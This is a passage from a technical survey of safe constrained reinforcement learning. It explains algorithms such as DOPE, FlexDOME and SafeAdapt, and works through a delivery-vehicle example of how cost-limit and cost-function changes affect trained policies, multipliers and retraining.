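- Of all the transition models that are consistent with the data, it plans with the most favourable one.

A linear program over occupancy measures then chooses the policy and the transition model together. If the margin were 1/√n after n trials, an action with an average cost of 0.2 would count as 0.7 after four trials and as 0.3 after 100. The reward bonus is several times the margin, and the multiplier includes H divided by the slack. The agent therefore tries unfamiliar actions as far as the pessimistic cost estimate allows.

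Planning with a favourable model could understate the cost, but Bura and colleagues prove that the margin's term for uncertainty about transitions covers this error. With high probability, no policy used during the run exceeds the limit, and regret grows in proportion to √K, apart from logarithmic factors. The average loss per episode then halves whenever the number of episodes, K, quadruples.

Halving the slack between the cost limit and the baseline's cost doubles the regret bound and quadruples K₀, the number of episodes that run only the baseline. K₀ is proportional to S²AH⁴/(slack)² for S states, A actions and H steps per episode. One of the test problems is a media player that chooses between a fast and a slow connection, with 21 buffer levels, ten steps per episode, a cost limit of 5 and a baseline cost of 1. For this problem, the formula gives about 550,000 baseline-only episodes,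 before constants and logarithmic factors.

Bura and colleagues compared DOPE with an algorithm by Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta that is optimistic without being pessimistic about cost. That algorithm learned the media task fastest but substantially violated the limit. They also tested OptPess-LP, from *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021), which has the margin and the bonus but not the favourable model. It never violated the limit, but it kept returning to the baseline for long periods because unfamiliar actions looked too costly. DOPE also never violated the limit, and its regret was much lower. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) keeps DOPE's structure, including the opening phase with the baseline, and narrows the estimates of reward and cost.

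An agent with no safe baseline has to accept some constraint violations while it finds one. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits these violations to an initial estimation phase and proves that, with high probability, none occur afterwards. The length of this phase grows with the square of the number of states.

### Near-constant violation without cancellation

Zuo and colleagues' algorithm, FlexDOME, also does without a known safe policy. It assumes that some policy stays strictly within every limit, but the designer has to supply the size of that policy's slack, Ξ. The algorithm is a primal-dual loop with a safety margin mₜ that shrinks over time. Written for costs, its multiplier rule is

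λ ← (1 − ητ) λ + η (J_C − (d − mₜ)), kept between 0 and 4H/Ξ,

where η is the step size and τ sets the strength of two stabilising terms. One is the factor (1 − ητ), which pulls λ slightly towards zero at each update. The other is a small reward for random behaviour, which prevents abrupt changes of policy. Together they damp the oscillations that would otherwise break through the margin. Unlike DOPE, FlexDOME uses optimistic estimates for the constraints as well as the rewards, and relies on the margin to make up for this.

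The margin shrinks as t^(−1/6), where t is the episode number. The effect of the starting policy shrinks as t^(−1/2) and the optimisation error as t^(−1/3), both faster than the margin. The errors from limited data and from the stabilising terms shrink about as fast as the margin, so the margin needs a large enough constant factor to cover them. After some episode the margin exceeds the combined error, and violations stop. Total strong violation over T episodes therefore grows at most logarithmically in T, which is what "near-constant" means here.

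FlexDOME's strong regret grows as T^(5/6) over T episodes, so halving the average loss takes 64 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many at a √T rate. Some earlier algorithms achieve √T for both strong regret and strong violation, but only for an average over all the policies in the run. FlexDOME's guarantee covers the latest policy, which is the one a designer would deploy. In earlier algorithms with guarantees for the latest policy, strong violation grew as T^(6/7) or T^0.93. Ignoring constants, that is a total violation of about 139,000 or 380,000 over a million episodes.

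Total violation can be very large even if it hardly grows, because the proof allows the maximum possible violation in every episode of an initial period whose length contains the factor H⁹. For episodes of five steps, that factor is about two million. Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on random problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps, and multiplied the margin by 10⁻⁵ because the theoretical one was too conservative. FlexDOME kept violations near zero while its two competitors oscillated, but it had slightly more regret than one of them when the limit was fixed. The theorem does not cover the version they tested, because its margin was so much smaller.

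The proof also covers a limit that the agent observes only through noisy samples, provided the true value never changes. FlexDOME estimates the limit by averaging all past samples. If the true limit fell from 25 to 10 after 1,000 episodes, the estimate would still be about 17.5 after another 1,000.

### Rescues and warnings in larger problems

The guarantees for SNO-MDP, DOPE and FlexDOME all require finitely many states and actions, and the exact Lyapunov method needs a model that a computer can solve. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) bounds regret for an agent with a safe prior policy and a learned model, provided that the model's uncertainty estimates cover the true dynamics, which is hard to verify for a neural network. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, say that deep reinforcement learning typically cannot guarantee that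 the agent never runs an infeasible policy during training. Methods for larger problems try to reduce the number of violations instead.

Turchetta and colleagues use a second program, the teacher, to supervise the learning agent, the student. The teacher has a set of interventions, each consisting of trigger states and a rescue that moves the student from a trigger state to a safe one. If the student cannot reach an unsafe state without first passing through a trigger state, training is completely safe. The student must also learn to stay safe without the teacher, so the teacher limits how often it may need rescuing. Suppose the original limit is 0.1 failures per episode. A student that still needs a rescue in one episode out of five needs too many, because without the teacher each rescue could become a failure.

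The teacher learns which interventions to use, and when to switch, by training a series of students and comparing their final performance. In one task, a student has to cross a partly frozen lake. Gentle rescues that put it back one step helped it find the goal, but it came to depend on them. Rescues that sent it back to the start made it too cautious to reach the goal at all. The best curriculum began with the gentle rescues and then switched.

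Turchetta and colleagues also trained students to land a simulated spacecraft, using a narrow and a wide rescue zone. The table gives averages over ten students.

| Training | Successful landings afterwards | Failures afterwards | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned curriculum | 88.4% | 10.5% | 1.6 |
| Narrow zone only | 72.4% | 30.0% | 1.0 |
| Wide zone only | 81.4% | 17.6% | 3.4 |
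| No teacher | 90.1% | 7.9% | 1,228.8 |

The learned curriculum cut failures during training by a factor of more than 700 with almost no loss of performance. Students with noisy sensors also benefited, failing about 3 times in training instead of 1,652. But the safety came from the rescues, which set the spacecraft's speed to zero in mid-air, and a real project would need equipment that could do something similar. Once the teacher was gone, one landing in ten failed. If a rescue controller can stay in place after training, it becomes a filter on the agent's actions.

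Mani and colleagues warn the agent about upcoming costs instead of intervening to prevent them. They argue that early penalties make agents too timid. In a grid world surrounded by water, an agent without information about danger ended up moving back and forth between a few squares near the start. Their method trains a network on the agent's past episodes to predict how many steps separate each state from the next cost. The policy receives this prediction as part of the state and can be trained with any constrained algorithm.

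On a task where a robot hand has to turn a pen without dropping it, this reduced CPO's failures during training from 6,667 to 4,797 and raised its return from 4,154 to 7,176. Three other algorithms also had 20 to 31 per cent fewer failures. The benefit was less consistent in a driving simulator, where total cost fell by 26 per cent for CPO but by only 3 per cent for another algorithm, CRPO. On Safety Gym's Goal task, CPO's cost fell from 16.1 to 14.9 per 1,000 steps, with a limit of 10. Mani and colleagues report this as a 20 per cent reduction, which is correct for the excess above the limit, but the cost itself fell by 7 per cent. The agent still exceeded its limit on average over training.

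The prediction depends on the cost function but not on the cost limit. Mani and colleagues trained the network on the Button task and reused it, without further training, for a new CPO agent on Goal. The agent learned faster than plain CPO but ended up performing worse than an agent whose network was trained on Goal from the start, because costs occur in different places in the two tasks. Training the reused network further on Goal closed the gap.

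## What a rule change does to a trained policy

At a limit of 7, the delivery vehicle's best policy is to drive at medium speed 60 per cent of the time and fast the other 40 per cent. The limit and the costs of the three speeds determined these percentages, but the policy contains only the percentages themselves. If the owner lowers the limit to 3 after training, the vehicle will therefore drive exactly as before.

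The same is true of an ordinary neural-network policy, whose only input is the state. In *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) observe that most methods fix the cost limit during training and produce policies that are hardly usable at other limits. They give the example of a car that could accept a different limit on an empty motorway than in a crowded city. Their policies take the limit as a second input, which requires a different kind of training.

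### Where training leaves the rule

A Lagrangian method usually trains two critics, one for reward and one for cost, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The cost critic predicts the policy's future cost, so it depends on the policy and the cost function but not on the limit, which is used only to update the multiplier. For the vehicle's 60/40 policy, it predicts 7 whatever the limit is. The critic therefore stays correct for the old policy when the limit changes, but when the cost function changes, it is wrong in every state from which the agent may still take an action whose cost has changed.

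Updating the multiplier alone does not help either. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a fixed policy with mean cost c and cost limit d, the multiplier λ is chosen to minimise λ(d − c), which is linear in λ. The minimum is at zero if the policy is under the limit and at the highest permitted value if it is over. With the vehicle's cost at 7 and a new limit of 3, the expression is −4λ, so λ would rise indefinitely unless capped. The correct new value is 0.8, but λ can settle there only if the policy changes in response.

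Some agents have no separate policy network. They predict the value of each available action and take the best one. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, built two agents of this type. The simpler one, SafeDQN, trains a single critic on reward minus λ times cost, so the multiplier affects every prediction and a large change in λ means relearning the whole critic. The other, SafeDSR, predicts reward Q and cost K separately and chooses the action with the highest

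Q(s, a) − λ (K(s, a) − d).

Editing the limit d in this formula does not change the ranking of the actions, because the term λd is the same for every action. Editing λ would change the ranking, but the formula does not give the right λ for a new d.

SafeDSR also splits its cost prediction into two factors. The first is a successor representation, which counts discounted future visits in terms of learned features, similar to an occupancy measure that starts from a particular state and action. The second is a set of weights that gives the cost of each feature. A new cost function directly invalidates only the weights. However, the visit counts still describe the old policy, so the new prediction is the cost of taking an action and then following that policy.

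Girstl and colleagues tested how much this matters in a small two-dimensional world with four possible moves. The agent learned to reach a goal with a cost limit of 5, where each step inside a marked area cost 1. They then either replaced the diamond-shaped cost area with a large square, which left less safe ground, or swapped the safe and costly ground, keeping small safe connections to the start and the goal. Relearning the weights alone moved the agent's paths towards the new safe ground. Training the rest of the model as well helped agents whose feature network had been trained in advance on random positions from the whole map, but sometimes harmed agents without this preparation. Girstl and colleagues suspect that the unprepared agents lacked useful features for the areas that the old constraint had kept them out of. If so, the old constraint also leaves gaps in what the agent has learned.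 The evidence is mostly drawings of paths, because rewards under different cost maps are not comparable.

### Four kinds of rule change

A designer can change a limit, a cost function, the set of constraints or the form of a constraint. Each change alters a different part of the linear program and affects the old cost critic differently.

| Change | Vehicle example | Effect on the linear program | Old cost critic |
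|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 7 becomes 3 | One number on the right-hand side changes | Still correct for the old policy |
| Cost function | Medium speed now costs 1 per step | The coefficients of one constraint change | Wrong |
| Set of constraints | A noise limit joins the cost limit | A constraint appears or disappears | Does not cover the new cost |
| Form | Every run, not the average, must stay within 7 | The same program no longer expresses the rule | Predicts the average but not the spread |

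The next table shows how four new cost limits affect the vehicle. The old policy has a cost of 7 and a reward of 8.8 under all four. The last column is a forecast from the old multiplier of 0.4, which is explained later in this section.

| New limit | Old policy | New best policy | Best reward | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Exceeds the limit by 4 | Slow 40%, medium 60% | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| 6 | Exceeds the limit by 1 | Medium 80%, fast 20% | 8.4 | 8.4 |
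| 9 | Feasible, gives up 0.8 of reward | Medium 20%, fast 80% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 12 | Feasible, gives up 1.2 of reward | Always fast | 10 | 10.8 |

The old policy still satisfies a relaxed limit, so a designer may reasonably leave it in place. Tightening the limit makes the old policy infeasible immediately if it was using its full allowance. At a limit of 3, the right multiplier is 0.8. Re-solving the problem with the old multiplier of 0.4 would not produce a feasible policy, because every policy that is optimal under that multiplier has a cost of at least 5.

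**Changing the cost function.** Suppose the limit stays at 7 but medium speed now costs 1 per step, the same as fast. The old policy's cost rises to 10. Fast driving earns more reward than medium for the same cost, so the best policy is to drive slowly 30 per cent of the time and fast 70 per cent, for a reward of 8.2. The multiplier λ rises from 0.4 to 0.6. If the designer corrected the costs but kept λ at 0.4, the best policy would be to drive fast all the time, at a cost of 10.

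Tercan and Ozay say that a policy has (δ, ε)-regret if it exceeds the limit by at most δ and earns at most ε less than the best policy allowed the same excess. After the limit drops to 3, the vehicle's old policy has δ = 4 and ε = 0, because it costs 7 and no policy with that cost earns more. Tightening a limit always leaves ε at 0 if the old policy was optimal and exactly met the old limit. After medium speed is reclassified, δ is 3 and ε is 1.2, because the old policy costs 10 and earns 8.8, while always driving fast costs the same and earns 10.

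**Changing the set of constraints.** Suppose the city adds a limit of 3 on noise, and each fast step makes 1 unit of noise. The old policy makes 4 units. The new best policy is medium 70 per cent of the time and fast 30 per cent, which earns 8.6. Its original cost is 6.5, below the limit of 7, so that limit no longer restricts the policy and its multiplier falls from 0.4 to 0. The noise limit has a multiplier of 0.2. Adding one rule can therefore change the multiplier of another, even if the other rule stays the same. Removing a constraint is like relaxing its limit completely.

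If the rule changes form so that every run, not just the average, must stay within 7, the 60/40 policy fails, since about half of its runs cost more than their average. A fixed timetable can meet the new rule with almost no loss of reward. Driving fast on steps one to four and step seven, and at medium speed on the rest, costs 6.99 on every run and earns 8.79. This policy needs the step number as an input, which the old one did not have.

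Some rule changes leave no feasible policy. If slow driving costs 0.1 per step, the lowest possible total cost is 1, so no policy can meet a limit of 0.5. A linear programming solver reports this directly. A Lagrangian method would keep raising λ by at least 0.5α per update, which at first looks like slow learning.

### When the best policy shifts and when it jumps

The best reward V(d) is a concave function of the limit, so it changes continuously inside the limit's range. A small change in the limit can still require a large change in the policy. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005), in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, call a policy robust if, after a small change in the limits, it needs only a small change to be feasible and optimal again. They note that optimal policies are not robust in general, and prove when they are.

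Their main result is that any stationary policy that avoids the actions an optimal policy never uses is itself optimal when each limit is set equal to that stationary policy's cost. The proof relies on the limits appearing only on the right-hand side of the linear program. Every action the old policy uses is already a best choice at the old multipliers, which do not depend on how often the policy uses each action. Changing the mix of actions therefore preserves the optimality conditions. If some limits have room to spare, the new policy must still meet them.

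With one constraint, an optimal policy needs to randomise between two actions in only one state, and Zadorojniy and Shwartz show that adjusting that probability is enough to keep the policy optimal over a range of limits. For the vehicle, this range is from 5, the cost of always driving at medium speed, to 10, the cost of always driving fast. At a limit of d, the share of fast driving should be (d − 5)/5, which is 40 per cent at 7 and 20 per cent at 6. A limit of 3 is below this range, so the policy must include some slow driving, and the multiplier changes too.

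Adjusting a single probability is convenient when the policy is a table. With a neural network, there is no single probability to adjust, because every weight affects the probabilities in many states and a trained policy usually randomises in every state.

Iyer and Hemachandra (2010), in *Sensitivity analysis and optimal ultimately stationary deterministic policies*, studied how optimal randomised policies respond to the limit and used the results to improve an algorithm for finding policies that eventually stop randomising. The two problems are related because each step of such a policy amounts to a small change of limit. The vehicle's policy of this kind takes four fast steps and makes one random choice before settling at medium speed. After one fast step at a limit of 7, the cost still available is 6, and since later costs count for less, the vehicle faces the original problem again with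 a limit of 6/0.9 = 6.67. Further fast steps reduce this to 6.30, 5.88 and 5.43. Always taking a fifth fast step would reduce the limit below 5, so the vehicle randomises to reach exactly 5 on average.

A small change to the cost function can change the best policy abruptly. Suppose the cost of medium speed rises gradually from 0.5 per step while the limit stays at 7. At 0.66, the best policy is medium 88 per cent of the time and fast 12 per cent, with a reward of 8.24. At 0.67, it is slow 30 per cent and fast 70 per cent, with a reward of 8.20. The best reward barely changes as the cost passes two thirds, where the two policies tie, but the vehicle stops using medium speed, which it had used most of the time. The old policy is still nearly as good at 0.67, where it exceeds the limit by less than 0.1, so a designer who can tolerate a violation that small has no reason to switch.

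In *Sensitivity of constrained Markov decision processes*, Altman and Shwartz (1991) examined small changes in cost functions and transition probabilities, and gave conditions under which the best reward is continuous in the discount factor. They were interested partly in adaptive policies, which rely on estimates of the environment. Each revised cost estimate affects such a policy like a small rule change, even though the real rule stays the same.

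A changed cost limit can also require new behaviour in states that the old policy never reached. Suppose a shortcut leads to a dangerous junction and the limit is zero. The agent never takes the shortcut, so its policy can be optimal whatever it would do at the junction. If the limit rises slightly, the best policy takes the shortcut occasionally and has to act well at the junction. The old policy's action probabilities there may be completely wrong, however small the change in the limit.

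### What the old multiplier predicts

Since the multiplier is the slope of the graph of V, it estimates what a small change of limit will cost in reward. For a change of any size it gives a bound, as Boyd and Vandenberghe prove in *Convex Optimization*. For a reward to be maximised, the bound is

V(d′) ≤ V(d) + λ (d′ − d).

This is the forecast in the table of new limits. It is exact at 6 and 9 because the graph is straight from 5 to 10, and too high at 3 and 12. The forecast is never too low, so it can understate the loss from tightening a limit or overstate the gain from relaxing it, but never the reverse. Boyd and Vandenberghe conclude that a large multiplier guarantees a large loss from tightening, while a small one guarantees that relaxing the limit will gain little. A small multiplier does not guarantee a small loss from tightening. At the kink at d = 5, for example, 0.4 is a valid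 multiplier, but tightening the limit by one unit loses 0.8.

Tercan and Ozay suggest using such bounds to decide whether to solve a problem again. Subtracting the old policy's reward from the bound gives the most that a new policy could gain. For the vehicle at a limit of 9, that is 9.6 − 8.8 = 0.8. If a gain of that size would not justify retraining, and the old policy is still feasible, the designer can keep it.

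The test is also quick. In the pendulum experiment, solving the problem again for every random starting distribution took about 16 minutes, while computing the bound took 0.03 seconds. The three old policies passed the test in 26, 1 and 51 per cent of cases, and were actually good enough in 33, 1 and 51 per cent. The test tends to err by rejecting policies that are good enough. A second bound, from the theory of perturbed linear programs, also limits how far the best reward can fall, but it was looser. On random problems with the most distant starting distributions, its upper limit was typically 9 per cent too high, compared with 0.3 per cent for the multiplier bound.

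A changed cost function needs more care because costs appear in the constraints of the dual problem. If costs only rise, the old dual solution still satisfies those constraints, so the old reward remains an upper bound on the best reward under the new costs. For the vehicle with reclassified medium speed, the bound is 8.8 and the best reward is 8.2. If costs fall, the bound can fail. For example, when medium speed has a cost of 0.4 per step, the best reward at a limit of 7 is 9.

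All these calculations assume an exact solution. In deep reinforcement learning, the nearest equivalent is to train policies at two limits and compare them. Spoor and colleagues did this for limits of 25 and 10 on four navigation tasks with the Point robot. The table shows their results for the plain multiplier rule, and the last column gives the difference in return divided by the difference in cost.

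| Task | Return (cost) at limit 25 | Return (cost) at limit 10 | Return lost per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 41.8 (19.9) | 42.4 (9.6) | About 0 |
| Goal | 22.8 (25.5) | 6.6 (9.1) | 0.98 |
| Button | 5.6 (26.7) | 0.5 (7.8) | 0.27 |
| Push | 4.4 (25.4) | 0.6 (8.9) | 0.23 |

The same change of limit barely reduces the return on Circle but removes 71 per cent of it on Goal. On Button and Push, the robot loses less return per unit of change in the limit, but it had little to begin with and loses about nine tenths of it. The Circle result is uncertain because returns at the limit of 25 varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 10. It is also hard to reconcile with the curve that Spoor and colleagues drew from fixed multipliers, which is steep below a cost of about 20.

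A multiplier λ taken from training is a rough guide at best. When Spoor and colleagues picked the fixed multiplier that should have given a cost of 25 on Circle, the trained policies had a mean cost of 4.75. Their return was 45.2, close to the best on that task, so the error in cost hardly affected the reward. Where return changes little with cost, many different costs correspond to nearly the same multiplier, so a small error in λ can change the policy's cost a lot.

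## Re-optimising after the change

After a rule change, a designer can sometimes replan, which means finding a new policy by computation alone. If the delivery vehicle's limit drops from 7 to 3, its owner can solve the linear program again without moving the vehicle. Replanning requires a model of the environment. Without one, the agent has to relearn by acting in the environment again, and it may do harm while it explores. Policies trained with CPO or a Lagrangian method normally need relearning, because these algorithms don't build a model.

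A new rule does not change the transition probabilities. For example, a car travelling at a given speed needs the same distance to brake whatever the speed limit is. A model an agent learned under the old rule is therefore still correct under the new one, but it may be incomplete because the old rule kept the agent out of some states.

### Exploring once and planning later

*A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) avoids such gaps by having the agent explore before it receives any rewards or costs. The algorithm counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state. Before each episode, it computes which policy would lead to the greatest total uncertainty about the transitions, and the agent follows it. The resulting model is accurate enough for any reward and cost functions the designer chooses later.

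The designer then attaches rewards and costs to the recorded episodes, and a planning loop finds the policy:

1. Choose a weight for the reward and for each cost.
2. Use the model to compute the best policy for the weighted sum.
3. Run that policy for one episode to estimate its totals.
4. Shift the weights towards the requirements that these totals miss.

The loop treats a target level of reward as one more requirement, and a search finds the highest level compatible with the limits. The final policy picks one of the loop's policies at random at the start of each episode.

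Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, exploration takes at least H⁴SA/ε² episodes for S states, A actions, H steps per episode and an error of ε, while the loop takes about H²/ε². With 20 states, five actions and five steps, exploration therefore takes at least 2,500 times as many episodes as the loop, and each later rule adds relatively few. However, the agent explores without any safety limit. The loop's trial episodes can also break the new rule, and the final policy may violate it by up to ε.

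Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) also make the exploration phase safe in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*. Their framework, SWEET, starts with a baseline policy whose expected cost is below the exploration limit by a known margin. For every other policy, it adds the model's uncertainty to the predicted cost and rules the policy out if the sum is too high. It then chooses the remaining policy about which the model is most uncertain. Until the model can predict the baseline's cost accurately, the agent is limited to slightly randomised versions of the baseline. Exploration ends when the uncertainty about every permitted policy is below a threshold.

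A new rule may permit policies that the exploration limit ruled out. SWEET can still plan for such a rule because its measure of uncertainty is concave. Suppose the agent can stay within the exploration limit by using a forbidden policy in 1 per cent of episodes and the baseline policy in the rest. The uncertainty for the forbidden policy is then at most 100 times the uncertainty for this mixture, so a strict enough stopping threshold limits both.

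Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no policy used during exploration exceeds the limit and the final policy meets the new limit. Their algorithms need as many episodes as the best methods without safety constraints, up to constant factors. The proof requires some slack under every new rule, and the algorithms cover only environments with finitely many states or with transition probabilities of a simple, low-rank form.

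### Resuming training under a tighter limit

An agent without a model usually starts relearning from its old policy, which is called a warm start. Suppose the policy of the two-weight network from the discussion of CPO has a cost of 25 when the limit drops from 25 to 10. A recovery step lowers the predicted cost by at most 2.83, so five steps can bring it to 10.9, and the sixth update can reach 10. Each recovery step also lowers the predicted reward by 1.41. Before each of these six updates, the agent collects a batch of data with a policy that exceeds the new limit. If a batch has 50,000 steps and an episode has 1,000, the agent runs 300 episodes with policies that exceed the limit.

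A Lagrangian method responds only as fast as its multiplier λ rises. When the delivery vehicle's limit drops from 7 to 3, λ has to double from 0.4 to 0.8. If the learning rate α is 0.02 and the vehicle always finds the best policy for the current λ, the first update raises λ to 0.48, because the old policy exceeds the new limit by 4. At any λ between 0.4 and 0.8, the best policy is to always drive at medium speed, which has a cost of 5. This exceeds the limit by 2, so each update adds 0.04 to λ. It takes eight more updates before slow driving becomes worthwhile, and the vehicle exceeds its limit throughout. A proportional term would shorten the delay.

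Both examples are calculations from the update rules. Stooke and colleagues changed limits during training, but only raised them. If retraining happens in a simulator, the excess costs harm nobody, and the designer can withdraw the old policy until the new one is ready.

A warm start does not always save time. *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) analyses how the starting policy affects CRPO, an algorithm without a multiplier. CRPO improves the reward while the policy meets every limit, and otherwise reduces one of the costs that are too high. After M updates with the best learning rate, the bounds on the lost reward and on the violation are both proportional to √(K/M), where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the best policy from the starting policy. The number of updates needed to guarantee a given accuracy is therefore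 proportional to K.

If the starting policy never takes some action that the best policy takes, K is infinite. The vehicle never drives slowly under its old policy, so we assume that its owner first changes the policy to drive slowly 1 per cent of the time. The table compares this starting policy with a uniform one, which chooses each speed a third of the time.

| New limit | Best policy | K, old policy as start | K, uniform start |
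|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Medium 80%, fast 20% | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Slow 40%, medium 60% | 1.48 | 0.43 |

At a limit of 6, the warm start needs about a sixth as many updates as the uniform start. At a limit of 3, it needs 3.5 times as many, because the policy has to relearn an action it had almost stopped taking. These ratios come from an upper bound, so actual training times may differ.

Khattar and colleagues' own method, Meta-SRL, learns a starting policy and a learning rate from a series of tasks. After each task, it moves the starting policy towards that task's solution, giving more weight to the states the solution visits often. Every action keeps a minimum probability, so K stays finite. As the number of tasks grows, the average error falls towards a level that depends on how far the tasks' solutions lie from the best common starting point. If this distance is zero, each new task eventually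 needs very little training.

Meta-SRL was tested on Frozen Lake, a grid with holes that the agent must avoid, on a swinging two-link arm called Acrobot, and on two simulated running robots. On the first two, it reached higher rewards and lower constraint violations sooner than other starting policies, even when the tasks had little in common. On Acrobot, a policy taken from another task earned high rewards but did not meet both constraints, which shows a risk of warm starts. The tasks differed in features such as rewards and transition probabilities, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of a changed rule. The guarantee applies to the average over tasks, so it allows a large violation on one of them.

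### Old critics and new costs

When the cost function changes, the reward critic is still correct for the old policy, but the designer must correct the cost critic before it guides any updates. The quickest way is to relabel old data with the new costs. Suppose the vehicle's log shows a discounted total of 6 steps at medium speed and 4 at fast, and medium speed now costs 1 per step, like fast speed. The old policy's new cost is 6 + 4 = 10, which the designer can calculate without any new driving. Miryoosefi and Jin's method similarly attaches costs to episodes that the agent has already recorded.

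With a neural network, the designer can recalculate the cost of every recorded step and retrain the critic on the results while keeping the policy fixed. The data should come from the latest policy, since the critic has to predict that policy's costs. Recalculating costs works only if the log contains whatever the new rule depends on. A log of speeds does not show how much noise the vehicle made, so a new noise limit would require new driving data.

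If nobody announces the change, the agent cannot relabel anything, so some algorithms discard old estimates at regular intervals. The algorithm in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2022) resets the critics to zero and the policy to uniform. *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) resets the estimates of future reward and of the constrained quantity to their highest possible values, but keeps the multiplier. After an announced rule change, such resets would discard knowledge of the task that is still correct.

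### Rules that keep changing

Ding and Lavaei allow the rewards, cost functions, limits and transition probabilities to change in every episode. The agent knows the current limit but observes costs only for the actions it takes. Ding and Lavaei use two measures of change. The first adds up the changes in the reward function, cost function and transition probabilities between episodes, and the second adds up the changes in the best policy. A new limit counts only in the second measure, and only if it changes the best policy. The two measures can differ greatly. When the cost of the vehicle's medium speed rises from 0.66 to 0.67, the cost function changes by 0.01, but the best policy's probabilities change by a total of 1.76 out of a possible 2.

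Let B be the sum of both measures over M episodes. For finitely many states and a known minimum slack in every episode, Ding and Lavaei prove that regret and total violation grow at most as M^(2/3) B^(1/3), ignoring other factors. If the rules eventually stop changing, B stays fixed, and the bound on average violation per episode halves whenever M grows eightfold. If they keep changing at a steady rate, B and the bound on total violation both grow in proportion to M, so the average violation need not fall.

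The algorithm also needs B, or an upper bound on it, in advance. This is a demanding assumption for safety rules, since it means knowing how much future rules will differ from present ones. Without a known slack, the agent needs a forecast of how much the constraints will vary in each period. Ding and Lavaei suggest energy systems, where demand forecasts are usually available. They also let episodes below the limit offset episodes above it, which is reasonable for balancing supply and demand but not for collisions.

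Wei and colleagues prove that total violation is zero, with regret that grows as K^(4/5) B^(1/3) over K episodes. If the agent doesn't know B, an outer algorithm learns which settings work best, and the exponent of K rises from 4/5 to 8/9. Here too, "zero violation" lets good episodes offset bad ones. The guarantee also holds only for very large K. With 20 states, five actions, five steps and a slack of 1, the formula requires more than 10²¹ episodes, even without its logarithmic factors.

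In this method, the multiplier changes only once per frame, a block of K^0.6 / B^(2/3) episodes. With K = 1,000,000 episodes and B = 8, a frame has about 1,000 episodes. If a rule becomes stricter at the start of a frame, the penalty per unit of violation stays the same until the frame ends.

*Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) considers an agent that does not know its limits and sees only noisy samples of them, such as a self-driving car in a foreign country with different traffic laws. The paper's algorithm, SPOT, estimates each limit from the most recent fraction γ of the episodes so far. In the earlier example, the limit fell from 25 to 10 after 1,000 episodes, and FlexDOME's estimate was still far too high at episode 2,000. With γ = 0.5, SPOT's estimate at that point is 10, because it uses only the last 1,000 episodes.

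Because the window grows, SPOT responds more slowly the longer the agent has been running. With the same γ, a change after 10,000 episodes needs another 10,000 to take full effect. A smaller γ shortens the delay but leaves fewer samples to average out the noise. To allow for errors, a cautious version of SPOT uses the strictest plausible limit, and an optimistic version uses the loosest.

In both versions, regret and total violation grow as √T over T episodes, the same rate as when the agent knows the limits. However, the theorem about the estimates compares them with a single true value, so it does not cover the period after a sudden change. SPOT is designed for finitely many states and actions, and Zuo and He exclude deep reinforcement learning from their scope. Usually a regulator or designer announces the new limit, so the agent does not need to estimate it.

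### Keeping an old rule during new training

Retraining for one purpose can destroy safe behaviour that the agent learned for another. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, prevent this by limiting how far each weight of the network may move. The designer provides a function that labels every action in every state as safe or unsafe. SafeAdapt then has three stages:

1. It lists every state with at least one unsafe action, along with the safe actions there.
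2. Around the weights of a policy that is already safe, it finds a range for each weight such that every combination within these ranges is safe. A technique called interval bound propagation calculates the possible outputs of the network for all these combinations at once.
3. It trains the policy on a new task with PPO. After each update, any weight outside its range moves back to the nearest end of the range.

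Here "safe" means that the most probable action is safe. If two actions in a state are safe, SafeAdapt requires their combined probability to exceed two thirds. At least one of them must then have a probability above one third, and all the unsafe actions together have less than one third.

Anisimov and colleagues compared SafeAdapt with ordinary PPO and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task. They tested them on Frozen Lake and Poisoned Apple, a grid where the agent must collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. In the new task, the holes or apples were in different places. The table gives averages over ten runs after training on the new task.

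| Task and method | Old task: dangerous states with a safe choice | Old task: safe episodes | Old task: reward | New task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, PPO | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, PPO | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
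| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

On Frozen Lake, ordinary PPO still chose safely in 88 per cent of the dangerous states, but nine episodes in ten were unsafe because the remaining dangerous states lay on the agent's path. SafeAdapt kept every episode safe and learned the new task as well as PPO did. On Poisoned Apple, the other methods forgot safe choices only in states that the agent did not visit. In larger versions of Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt remained safe on the old task but earned modestly less reward on the new one in the 8-by-8 grid.

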